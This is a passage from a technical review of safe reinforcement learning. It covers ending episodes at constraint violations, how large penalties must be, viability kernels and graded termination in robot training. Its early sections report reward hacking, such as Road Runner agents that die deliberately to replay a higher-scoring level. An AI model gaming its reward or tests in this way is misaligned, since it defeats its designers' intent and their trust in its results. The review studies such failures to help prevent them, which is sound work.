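Knox and colleagues calculated rewards and did not train any cars. Their calculations also left out discounting, which nearly all the original projects used in training. One objection to their test is that a heavy collision penalty might teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked permanently. They reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

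In another audited design, a stationary car could earn a quarter of the full step reward when the desired speed was 30 kilometres per hour. The designers ended the training episode if the car stopped with no obstacle or red light ahead, so that the car could not keep collecting reward by standing still.

### Dying to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player's bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote that chases it, and it loses a life if the coyote touches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that agents were already known to discover. The agent dies at a precise moment to make the game repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The researchers trained a program to block deadly moves, but after 16 million frames the agent found another version of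 the exploit. Their videos showed it moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for the coyote.

This agent died because losing a life led to more reward, whereas an agent that falls to escape step penalties gains because no more penalties follow. When comparing ending with continuing, the value after death is therefore the value of playing Level 1 again, rather than zero. A survival bonus would not solve the problem, since the agent would collect it on either level. Treating each lost life as the end of the episode would remove the gain from replaying, but it would also change the task.

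### Failures that look deliberate

Saunders and colleagues also trained Road Runner agents that received a large penalty for each death on Level 1 but were free to make deadly moves. The penalty exceeded the maximum reward for an episode by 15,000, so an agent could never gain by dying, but some agents still got stuck with a policy that killed them quickly. A video of one of these agents might look much like a video of the exploit, but this agent had failed to learn, and its deaths reduced its total reward.

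We also cannot tell from anecdotes how common these failures are. People are more likely to report a robot that seems to throw itself to the ground than one that learns slowly. Researchers also fix some failures before publishing. Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why they saw no blatant loopholes in the published driving work.

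The evidence is stronger where researchers changed a reward and retrained the agent, as Reda and colleagues did with the survival bonus and Naderi and colleagues with the penalty for dying in Crafter.

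## Does ending the episode at the first violation enforce the constraint?

Ending the episode enforces a constraint only if violating it never gets the agent more total reward than obeying it, counting the reward collected before the cut-off. Sun and colleagues proved that a low enough termination reward guarantees this in a task without randomness, as long as the agent has some way to stay safe. In a task with randomness, the agent may still accept a small risk of violation. Ending each run at a violation also differs from limiting the average amount of violation across runs. The agent never sees what happens after a violation, so it can't learn how to recover from one.

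### Building the early-terminated MDP

Suppose a warehouse robot works for 20 steps and may bump into the shelves at most twice. Each bump has a cost of 1, so the budget, C, is 2. Sun and colleagues convert a constrained MDP like this one into an early-terminated MDP.

They add an absorbing state, s_e, which represents the end of the episode, and include the running total of cost, b, in the state. Standing in the third aisle after one bump is then a different state from standing there after two. The total is necessary because one more bump ends the episode only in the second case, and in an MDP the next state may depend only on the current state and action.

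While b is within the budget, the robot moves and earns rewards as before. Once b exceeds the budget, every action leads to s_e and the agent receives the termination reward:

next state = T(s, a) if b ≤ C, otherwise s_e

reward = r(s, a) if b ≤ C, otherwise R_end

Here T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from state s in the original task. The robot's third bump raises b to 3 and ends the episode. Read literally, the reward formula adds R_end again at every remaining step, but the proof includes it only once.

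### Why a low enough termination reward works

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, if R_end is low enough, the best policy in the early-terminated MDP is also optimal for the constrained problem. The proof divides policies into those that stay within the budget and those that exceed it.

A policy that stays within the budget never triggers the cut-off. It passes through the same states and earns the same rewards in both problems, so the best safe policy has the same value, V_safe, in both. A policy that exceeds the budget earns ordinary rewards until the violation and then R_end. If V_before is the most that any such policy can collect before its violation, then

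best value = the larger of V_safe and V_before + R_end.

Lowering R_end reduces the return from violating the constraint but not the return from staying within it. Once R_end is below V_safe − V_before, the best policy is a safe one. For example, suppose the warehouse robot can earn at most 12 within its budget, but a reckless route earns 15 before the third bump ends the episode. Any R_end below −3 makes the careful route better. With an R_end of zero, the robot still does better on the reckless route.

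McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an earlier framework for giving the agent an incentive to take unsafe actions. Its episodes end when the agent exceeds the budget, but the agent keeps the reward it has collected by then.

Proposition 1 guarantees that a low enough R_end exists but gives no formula for it. The values in common use vary a good deal. In the tasks that *SafeExplorer* describes, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah loses 1 point on the step that ends its episode, while a four-legged one called Ant receives its survival bonus of 1 on that step. Even Ant's bonus may satisfy the condition, because a robot that falls early also loses all its later rewards, so a designer can't judge an ending from R_end alone.

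The proof relies on three assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic, so that a given policy either always exceeds the budget or never does. The horizon must be fixed, because an agent that could collect undiscounted reward for any length of time before breaking the rule could gain enough to outweigh any penalty. At least one safe policy must also exist. Otherwise, the early-terminated MDP still has a best policy, but that policy breaks the rule at the point that yields the most total reward, and training would not alert the designers. McMahan and Zhu's method for a related problem reports that the task is infeasible when no safe policy exists.

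### A limit on each run and a limit on the average

In a deterministic world, a fixed policy incurs the same cost on every run, so a limit on the average cost is also a limit on each run. In a random world, a policy can meet the average limit while exceeding it on some runs. In PointGather, one of Sun and colleagues' test tasks, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs. Each bomb costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, which permits an average of one bomb in every ten games. If the software ended each game once its cost passed 0.1, the first bomb would always end it. An agent that hit a bomb in one game out of twenty would be well within the average limit, yet it would lose the rest of that game and receive R_end as well. If R_end is harsh, the agent may give up a policy that the average limit allows.

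A mild R_end can have the opposite effect. Suppose a shortcut adds 2 points to the agent's expected return but carries a 1 per cent chance of a violation, in which case the agent loses 100 points through the penalty and missed reward. The expected loss is 1 point, so the agent takes the shortcut and violates the constraint on one run in a hundred. Raising the loss to 300 points would stop it, but a similar shortcut with a 0.1 per cent risk would still be worth taking, because the penalty needed to deter a violation grows as the violation becomes less likely.

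If a gust of wind can topple a robot no matter what the robot does, no policy is safe on every run, and the third assumption of the proof fails. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that in a random environment, whether the agent can stay safe from a given state is a matter of probability rather than a yes-or-no question. A limit on the average cost, or on the chance of a violation, can still make sense in such an environment.

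McMahan and Zhu study the requirement that the running cost never exceed the budget at any step of any run. Their example is a car, which cannot keep driving on an empty tank even if it would have enough fuel on average. They also add the running cost to the state, but instead of waiting for a violation, they remove every action that could take the total over the budget. This prevents violations, but it requires knowing what each action might cost, whereas early termination only requires software that can detect a violation.

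An agent that ignores its running cost can do far worse than one that tracks it. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability. On the second step, the agent can take 100 points at a cost of 1, or nothing at no cost. An agent that remembers the first cost can safely take the points whenever that cost was 0, while one that forgets must always refuse them or risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu proved that the loss from forgetting can be arbitrarily large even in a task with one state, two actions and two steps. Proposition 1 covers only policies that ignore b, but Sun and colleagues recommend that, in tasks with a real budget, designers tell the agent how much budget and how many steps remain.

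Even with that information, the best policy may be hard to compute. Choosing which costly actions to fit within a budget includes the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. No known method solves every large case efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show that the difficulty remains even when costs and rewards are deterministic, so converting a budget task into an early-terminated one doesn't make it easy to solve. The task becomes manageable if costs need only a few digits of precision or if the designers tolerate a slight overshoot.

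*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that still track a budget. Sauté RL adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the objective so that the agent aims to stay within the budget on every run. Simmer varies the budget during training.

### How much learning the cut-off can save

Sun and colleagues derive their regret ratio from a 2013 theorem about deterministic tasks, according to which the best possible algorithm has a worst-case regret of

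2 × H × number of states × number of actions,

where H is the number of steps in an episode. If violations end the episode, the algorithm only has to learn about the permitted states and the one absorbing state. Writing |S| for the number of states and |S_c| for the number of forbidden ones, that leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1 states. H and the number of actions cancel, so the ratio of the two regrets is the one given earlier:

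|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1).

With 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, the worst-case regret on the full task is 1,600. If 7 states are forbidden, early termination replaces them with one absorbing state, which leaves 4 states and reduces the regret to 640, a factor of 2.5. If only one state is forbidden, the absorbing state takes its place and the regret stays at 1,600.

This saving isn't guaranteed on any particular task, because the ratio compares two worst cases that need not arise in the same task. The figure for the full task comes from a case where the constraint is so loose that every policy satisfies it, while the figure for the early-terminated task assumes that |S_c| states are forbidden. However, the calculation also leaves out the steps saved by ending episodes early, such as the 17 saved when a 20-step episode stops after 3.

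Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, make a similar argument for language models that learn to reason. A model that makes a mistake early in an answer normally keeps writing up to the length limit, which wastes computation and adds noise to the training signal. Their method uses probabilities the model already computes to estimate how badly an answer is going, and stops the answer once the estimate is well above its expected level. It is meant to save computation on failed attempts and involves no safety constraint.

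### Tests in mazes, navigation and walking

Sun and colleagues tested their approach in 2021 with a modified version of TD3, a standard algorithm for learning continuous movements. In the maze, the agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal at the edge without touching lava. It earned 30 points for every step at the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step. Touching lava ended the episode with a reward, R_end, of −10. An agent that wandered for all 32 steps without reaching the goal lost only 3.2 points, so it had no reason to touch lava just to end the episode early.

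Their method succeeded 10 times out of 10 in an easy maze and 8 times out of 10 in a hard one. Plain TD3 succeeded twice in each. Of two algorithms designed for constrained problems, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) succeeded 4 times in the easy maze and never in the hard one, and PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises violations by an adjustable amount, succeeded 3 times in the easy maze and once in the hard one. Their method combined early termination with a new network design, and the comparison doesn't include that design without early termination, so the scores can't show how much of the gain came from ending episodes.

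For tasks with a budget, Sun and colleagues set the budget to zero, so the episode ended at the first cost. The usual budgets were 25 for a simple robot and 50 for a car in two navigation tasks from the Safety Gym collection, and 0.1 bombs per episode in PointGather. The method achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost. In the car task, it gave both a higher reward and a lower cost than telling the agent its remaining budget and time.

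Zero tolerance fails if the agent has to use some of its budget to finish the task. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts inside a closed ring of ground that incurs a cost, with a budget of 1, enough to cross the ring once. If the first contact ends the episode, the agent never learns how to behave on the other side.

A separate implementation had mixed results. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page for the OmniSafe safe-learning library, covers two early-terminated methods with a cost limit of 25. In most of the tasks with a speed limit for simulated robots, average costs were far below 25, and for the humanoid they were zero. But in five of the eight navigation tasks, each method averaged a cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation. The agents probably kept reaching the cost limit, and the software stopped them there. If so, the cut-off kept the recorded cost within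 the limit, and the agents had not learned to stay within it themselves.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of early termination more directly on a simulated hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid, using the same algorithms with and without it. Both plain TD3 and the modified version learned to move when a fall ended the episode, and neither learned when it didn't. The researchers had removed the survival bonus during training, so it can't explain the difference. However, a robot rewarded for moving fast gains little by falling over. Sun and colleagues call such constraints loose, because the best unconstrained policy already satisfies them. The experiment is good evidence that ending episodes speeds up learning, but it doesn't test whether an agent will give up reward to satisfy a constraint.

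### A missing step in the printed algorithm

As *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, programs usually multiply the estimated value of the next state by a factor that is 0 at a true ending and 1 otherwise, which removes that value when an episode terminates.

Sun and colleagues' printed algorithm has no such factor. It adds R_end to the reward on the violating step and stops the episode, but still includes the next state's estimated value in the learning target. Suppose the violating step gives −10, γ is 0.99 and the network estimates the next state's value at 200. The target should be −10, but the printed formula gives 188. The network extrapolates the 200 from nearby permitted states, and no experience corrects it because the agent never acts from a state beyond the violation, so the violation could look attractive to the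 agent.

Sun and colleagues based their program on published TD3 code, so their experiments may have handled endings correctly even though the printed algorithm is missing a factor. Anyone working from the printed algorithm would need to add it.

### States that the agent never sees

An untrained agent that survives only a few steps per episode must learn to survive longer before it can collect data from states farther from the start. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and consider it the main difficulty in solving early-terminated problems.

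Their remedy is to help the agent generalise from the few states it has seen. They borrowed an idea from research on agents that learn many tasks, and treated each starting state as a separate task. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, takes in the last few states, actions and rewards. Its summary is an extra input to the network that chooses actions and to the one that estimates their value. A history of three steps worked well in all the mazes. *MOPA* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a later workshop version, also combines early termination with recurrent models.

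The modified agent did much better than plain TD3 in a maze where every episode began at the centre. The agent always knew its exact position, so it didn't need memory to work it out, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the recurrent network had improved generalisation. But the same design also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 standard control tasks, so part of its advantage may have nothing to do with early termination.

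Penalties can narrow an agent's experience too. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that receive heavy penalties early in training and remain too cautious, so they collect less varied data. Lowering the cost limit for CPO made it harder for the agent to overcome its early experience. Resetting a different kind of agent to make it less cautious significantly increased its failures during training.

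### After a violation

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. They compare this to people, who tend to stop as soon as they meet danger and rarely learn to behave safely within it. But a trained agent is seldom ideal, and even a perfect policy can't prevent someone from shoving a robot into a violation.

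Proposition 1 does not help in that situation. In the early-terminated MDP, every action after a violation leads to the same absorbing state, so all actions there are equally good and an optimal policy may choose any of them. Suppose training episodes end whenever a robot tilts by more than 57 degrees, as they do for the humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild*. If a push later tilts the robot to 60 degrees, its network has to extrapolate from smaller angles. It might still choose a sensible action, but training included no data on which actions work at that angle.

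How much an agent needs to learn to recover depends on the violation. The bicycle robot's engineers had little use for recovery, but a car that drifts over a lane marking should steer back, and a robot arm that presses too hard should ease off. *CaT* (2024), a paper on legged robots, objects to ending the episode at every violation because the agent then learns nothing inside the forbidden region and gets little guidance on how to leave it. The paper proposes ending the episode with a probability that increases as the violation gets worse.

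Other safe-learning methods can also leave an agent outside the safe region. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that an earlier method, RCRL, can't guarantee that such an agent will return, even when a way back exists. The agent might then go on violating the constraint indefinitely.

A designer can also reduce the reward in response to a violation without stopping the simulation. In the experiments in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a violation makes later rewards count for less, but the robot continues from where it is, so its training data include what happens after the violation. Sun and colleagues measured reward, cost and success, but did not test whether agents trained with a cut-off could recover if they started beyond it.

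## How large must the penalty for a violation be?

A penalty deters a violation if it takes away more reward than the agent could gain by breaking the rule. In a deterministic world, designers can calculate a sufficient penalty from the range of the step rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay between a fatal mistake and the violation. In a random world, they also need to know how much the agent's choices affect the chance of a violation. A penalty larger than necessary does no harm in a deterministic world if the agent already acts perfectly, but it may cause an agent that is still learning to learn slowly or stop moving.

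### A violation that follows at once

Suppose the reward at each step is at least r_min, and an action that breaks the rule ends the episode immediately, giving the agent R_end and nothing more. If the agent can instead stay safe forever, its total discounted reward is at least r_min/(1 − γ). If R_end is below this figure, the violation is worse than any way of staying safe. With a lowest step reward of −0.1 and a γ of 0.99, R_end must be below −10. If no step reward is negative, any R_end below zero is enough.

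Designers only need to know a task's lowest reward to use this rule, so it is often stricter than necessary. For example, the robot could earn 5 points at a goal 80 steps away. With this discount factor, its step rewards of −0.1 add up to −5.52 and the 5 points are worth 2.26, for a total of −3.26. An R_end of −4 would therefore be enough to make walking to the goal better than crashing.

### A violation that follows later

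In many tasks, the agent makes a violation unavoidable before it happens. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and call such a state irrecoverable. The collision penalty must be large enough to deter the agent from accelerating several steps earlier, even though the agent discounts the penalty over those steps and can expect to collect more rewards before the crash.

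Their calculation assumes a deterministic world in which a violation follows within H steps of the action that makes it unavoidable. After the violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C at every step. (C is a penalty here, not the cost budget of the previous section.) At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps after the fatal action and then loses C forever, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

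A safe action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ), as before. Multiplying both values by 1 − γ shows that the fatal action is worse if

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min.

Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

If the episode ends at the violation, a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) has the same effect as losing C forever. For step rewards between 0 and 1, the thresholds are:

| γ | H | C, per step | Equivalent single penalty | Highest possible return |
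|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 | 10 |

In the last row, the single penalty has to be 193 times the most the agent could ever earn. With a γ of 0.9, the agent counts a loss 50 steps away at about 0.5% of its size, so only a very large loss can outweigh the rewards it collects in the meantime.

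The sign of the step reward matters here too. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, raises the threshold for C by exactly 1. In the first row, the threshold rises from 0.11 to 1.11, and the single penalty rises from 10.6 to 110.6. If step rewards are high enough, no penalty is needed. With a γ of 0.99 and an H of 10, an ending worth zero is enough if the reward for the worst step is more than about 10 per cent of the reward for the best one.

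Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a learning algorithm. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and practises on short imagined sequences that start from situations it has met. The software recalculates C during training from the lowest and highest rewards so far. In their tests, three simulated robots had to move forward without falling, and a fourth had to do so without its head touching the ground. They reported that the algorithm earned similar rewards to several safe-learning algorithms that do not predict ahead, with far fewer violations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because prediction alone can help an agent foresee a fall.

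The experiments used a γ of 0.99 and an H of 10, which worked slightly better than 5. The longest possible delay between a fall becoming inevitable and the fall itself was unknown. If a robot could stay upright for 50 steps in that time, C would have to be six times as large (see the table), and the guarantee would not cover the value of C used in the experiments.

The guarantee also assumes an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. The agent in these experiments builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, showed that with such a bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, although a large enough one comes as close as the designers like. The agent gives every action some chance, however bad it is.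 If it has one safe and one unsafe action, the odds of the unsafe one are

e^(−gap/α) to 1,

where gap is the difference between their values and α sets the size of the bonus. With an α of 1, a gap of 1 leaves the unsafe action a 27 per cent chance, and a gap of 10 leaves it about 0.005 per cent. A penalty only just above the threshold of Thomas and colleagues may therefore be too small for this kind of agent. But above a different finite threshold, the agent's most probable action is the one that the constrained problem calls for, so designers can make it always take that action once training is over.

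### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a robot that drives along a shelf. The robot leaves the kernel when it drives over the edge, although it doesn't break until it hits the floor.

The robot in their example loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf and gains 1 per unit while it falls. It receives nothing more after it reaches the floor or the far end of the shelf. Suppose it starts at the edge, the far end is 5 units of time away and a fall lasts 1 unit. Without discounting, the robot avoids losing 5 points by falling and gains 1 on the way down, so the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 6.

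Discounting can lower or raise this threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe how far ahead an agent looks by a time horizon τ, where γ = e^(−1/τ). By their formula, the threshold is 5.4 for a τ of 10 and 4.4 for a τ of 1, because an agent with a shorter horizon gives less weight to the long drive to safety. For a τ of 0.2, the threshold rises to 59 because the floor is far beyond the agent's horizon. Lengthening the fall from 1 unit to 5 has a similar effect, raising the threshold for a τ of 1 from 4.4 to 295.

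Ending the episode at the edge of the shelf would avoid most of this. The penalty would immediately follow the mistake, and the robot would collect no reward during the fall. For a τ of 1, a penalty of about 1 would be enough, however long the fall. Massiani and colleagues likewise advise designers to penalise the earlier state whenever one doomed state leads to another.

Their main theorem concerns deterministic worlds in which rewards are bounded and failure follows within some fixed time after the agent leaves the kernel. There, some finite penalty is always enough to keep an optimal agent inside the kernel, and the agent then earns as much reward as any safe agent can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because an agent that never fails never incurs it. Sun and colleagues' Proposition 1 makes a similar guarantee for episodes of fixed length, but this theorem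 covers tasks without end and gives a formula for a sufficient penalty.

The Massiani formula compares the best rewards available outside the kernel with the value of the best safe policy from the worst state inside it. Thomas and colleagues instead assumed that a safe agent might earn only r_min forever. If designers know only that step rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two methods nearly agree. With a γ of 0.99 and a violation within 10 steps, the Massiani formula gives a single penalty of 11.6, and the Thomas method gives 10.6. The Massiani figure is higher by 1 because it includes a reward on the step when the failure occurs. Designers who know more about the kernel can get a lower figure from this formula, but they rarely know the kernel accurately.

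Rewards that seem harmless can greatly raise the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues calculated penalties for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a γ of 0.6. When they rewarded it only for resting exactly at its target, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave it 1 point whenever it was near the target position, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be about 111, because a satellite already certain to fail could still collect points as it flew past. A third reward function took away 1 point for high speed and a little for using the thruster. It required a penalty of about 136 because it made some safe states look worse than states where failure was certain. In the last two cases, the designers could change the step reward instead of raising the penalty.

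The theorem applies only when the agent must never fail. Designers who allow some risk can't generally use a penalty to set how much. In a small example from the same paper, the risk limit lets the agent take a failing action 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes that action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same return, so the agent may settle on any of them.

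### Random worlds and the Minmax penalty

In a random environment, an agent may be unable to avoid every violation, so designers can only ask for the lowest possible chance of one. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise that chance, whatever the task rewards are. In their chain-walk example, a very simple task, a penalty that is too small can lead to unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large can prolong learning.

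Suppose such an agent loses 1 point for each step along a chain of states, and loses 20 points on average by walking to a safe goal at the far end. It can also enter an unsafe state right away, for a penalty of P points. To lose as few points as possible, the agent will enter the unsafe state if P is below 20 and walk to the goal if P is above 20.

Now suppose that the walk ends in the unsafe state 80 per cent of the time. The agent loses 20 + 0.8P on average if it walks and P if it gives up at once. It walks only if 0.2P is more than 20, so P must be above 100. The penalty has to be five times as large as before because walking now reduces the chance of a violation by only a fifth.

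The theory behind the Minmax penalty originally gave an exact value for the reward on entering an unsafe state:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)D/K}.

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest task rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest average time a policy can take to finish the task. K, the controllability, is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of a safe ending. A riskier policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)D in task rewards and loses at least K times the penalty. In the dangerous walk, D is about 20, K is 0.2 and the rewards range from −1 to 0, so the formula gives −100, which agrees with the direct calculation.

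This limit on the gain holds only if zero lies between R_MIN and R_MAX. If every task reward is −1 and the designers leave out the zero rewards that follow the end of an episode, the formula gives −1. But an agent facing a 20-step walk would accept a penalty of 2 to avoid the walk.

The original theorem also states, incorrectly, that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all task rewards. Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 10 steps without any risk, earns 1 point there and receives 0 everywhere else. The formula gives a penalty of −10 or lower for this task, but the agent will go to the goal even with no penalty, because entering the unsafe state would forfeit the point. Even the weaker claim that any smaller penalty fails for some choice of task rewards can be false. The formula can give a larger penalty than necessary because the slowest policy need not be one of those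 that determine K.

Later work makes more modest claims. By 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave only upper and lower bounds for the Minmax penalty and stated that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means no known method can do so efficiently in every large case. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far for any state.

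That rule needs no extra settings, and the paper reports that agents learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. But the penalty can start far too low. With a γ of 0.9 and step rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary state values differ by at most 10, while the table above gives a threshold of 1,930 if a violation can take 50 steps to occur. After the agent receives some penalties, its lowest value estimate falls and the next penalty is larger. This may eventually raise the penalty to the threshold, but the penalty could also keep rising if some states make a violation unavoidable.

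Experiments suggest that when an agent estimates the penalty itself, the penalty adapts to how random the environment is. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the chance that an agent would slip in a grid world with lava. The agent learned either a short route to the goal or a longer, safer one, depending on that chance. With no slipping, a fairly small penalty was enough to keep it out of the lava. When the agent slipped more, the penalty grew, but the agent also failed more often because it started right beside the lava.

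They also tested the idea in a Safety Gym navigation task in which a collision ends the episode. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO, TRPO with an adjustable penalty, and constrained policy optimisation. The last two had a cost limit of zero. The agent with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions than the others but earned lower returns. The task also rewards movement towards the goal, so an agent that detours around hazards loses some of that reward.

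The assumptions behind the three approaches differ as follows:

| Approach | World | What designers must know | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Deterministic | Range of step rewards, longest time to a violation | A formula for a sufficient penalty |
| Massiani and colleagues | Deterministic | The same, or details of the viability kernel for a lower figure | Proof that a finite penalty is enough and that larger ones keep the optimum |
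| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Random, with episodes that always end | Range of task rewards, diameter, controllability | Bounds on the penalty that minimises the chance of a violation |

### Penalties that are too large

All these results describe an agent that has finished learning, but an agent that is still clumsy incurs the penalty more often. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each successful walk, falls on one attempt in five and earns nothing by standing still. Standing still is the better choice if 0.2 times the penalty is more than 0.8 × 10, which is true of any penalty above 40. If a skilled robot falls only once in a hundred attempts, walking is the better choice for any penalty below 990. A penalty of 100 could therefore stop the clumsy robot from practising enough to become skilled, even though a skilled robot would keep walking.

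Reda and colleagues' walking robots fit this account. If γ is 0.99, the survival bonus of 5 per step that kept them standing still has roughly the same effect as a penalty of 500 for falling. The more successful bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of about 100. This evidence is indirect because the researchers varied a bonus, not a penalty. Even an extreme penalty doesn't always make agents cautious. Some of Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agents kept dying quickly even though no possible reward could make up for a death.

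Large penalties also make values harder to estimate. Thomas and colleagues, like many others, train a neural network to minimise the square of its errors. If the penalty for a violation is 1,930 and the highest ordinary return is 10, an error of 1 per cent in the value of a violation is nearly twice that return. The network can also assign low values to safe states that resemble dangerous ones. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, because the values inside the kernel then depend on those outside. They consider it an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with such networks.

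For this reason they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though their theorem sets no upper limit. They also cite a Safety Gym benchmark in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints, and did better than constrained policy optimisation. So penalties can work well with neural networks if designers choose a suitable size. Designers who can't avoid a large penalty can raise it gradually as the agent improves, as Knox and colleagues suggested for cars.

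Too much pessimism about the future can have a similar effect to a large penalty. Thomas and colleagues' agent should, in theory, judge each action by the worst outcome its model considers possible, but they found that averaging the predictions worked better. They suspected that constant pessimism had discouraged exploration.

When outcomes are random, a very large penalty can make even a perfect agent give up almost everything else to avoid violations. Suppose one route earns 10 points with a 1 per cent chance of a violation, and another earns nothing with a 0.9 per cent chance. Once the penalty exceeds 10,000, the agent switches to the second route, giving up all its task reward to prevent an average of one violation per thousand trips. The Minmax penalty is meant to produce this choice, because it prioritises reducing the chance of a violation over any task reward. That may be right if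 a violation could kill someone, but it makes little sense if the robot would only scratch a table.

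## What changes if a violation only makes the end more likely?

Designers can make a violation remove only part of the agent's future reward. Larger violations remove more, and the simulation keeps running, so the agent can learn to recover. Researchers have used this graded termination to train robots that learned nothing when every violation cut off all later reward. However, if the agent expects its future rewards to be negative, scaling them down makes a violation attractive. Graded termination also can't generally keep an agent within a limit on total violations.

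### From the size of a violation to a chance of ending

In *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints, including limits on motor torque, joint speed and collisions. At each step, the software calculates this number for every constraint and uses the largest as the termination probability, δ (delta):

p_max × (size of the violation / recent worst violation)

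The size of a violation is the amount by which the robot exceeds a limit. The recent worst violation is a running average of the largest violation in each batch of training data. The software caps the ratio of the first to the second at 1. Designers choose p_max, the highest termination probability that a constraint can produce.

Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 1 unit, the recent worst excess is 4 units and p_max is 0.2. Then δ is 0.05. Once the robot has improved enough that its recent worst excess is 1 unit, the same violation gives a δ of 0.2. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the robot improves.

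*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) notes that using the largest number instead of the sum lets designers add constraints without retuning the others. The drawback is that once one violation has set δ, the agent loses nothing more by committing smaller ones at the same time.

The software does not toss a coin and stop the episode. It multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and replaces the usual end-of-episode marker, which is either 0 or 1, with δ. In its simplest form, the learning target becomes

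(1 − δ)r + γ(1 − δ)V(s′).

(The paper's text says to multiply rewards by δ, but its algorithm correctly uses 1 − δ.)

For example, a robot that earns 1 point per step forever, with a γ of 0.99, has a return of 100. A single violation with a δ of 0.05 lowers that return by 5 points. If the robot commits the same violation at every step, its return falls to about 16.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues set p_max to 1 for knee and body collisions and for excessive force on the feet. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that with these softer constraints, the best policy will generally still commit some violations where the extra reward exceeds the expected loss. In the example above, a single violation with a δ of 0.05 is worthwhile if it earns more than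 about 5.3 extra points.

### Tests on a four-legged robot

The researchers first compared methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs each. Robots trained with CaT earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. Those trained with a method that penalises violations earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robots earned nothing. The researchers suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback.

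Designers may avoid this problem by introducing strict limits gradually. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), the first round of training enforces only the limits on joint position.

The researchers then tested CaT on a real robot, Solo-12, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb onto a platform about as high as its body. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. In a second version, they treated following the commanded speed as a constraint instead of rewarding it. Success rose to 91 per cent, and torque violations rose to 1.7 per cent.

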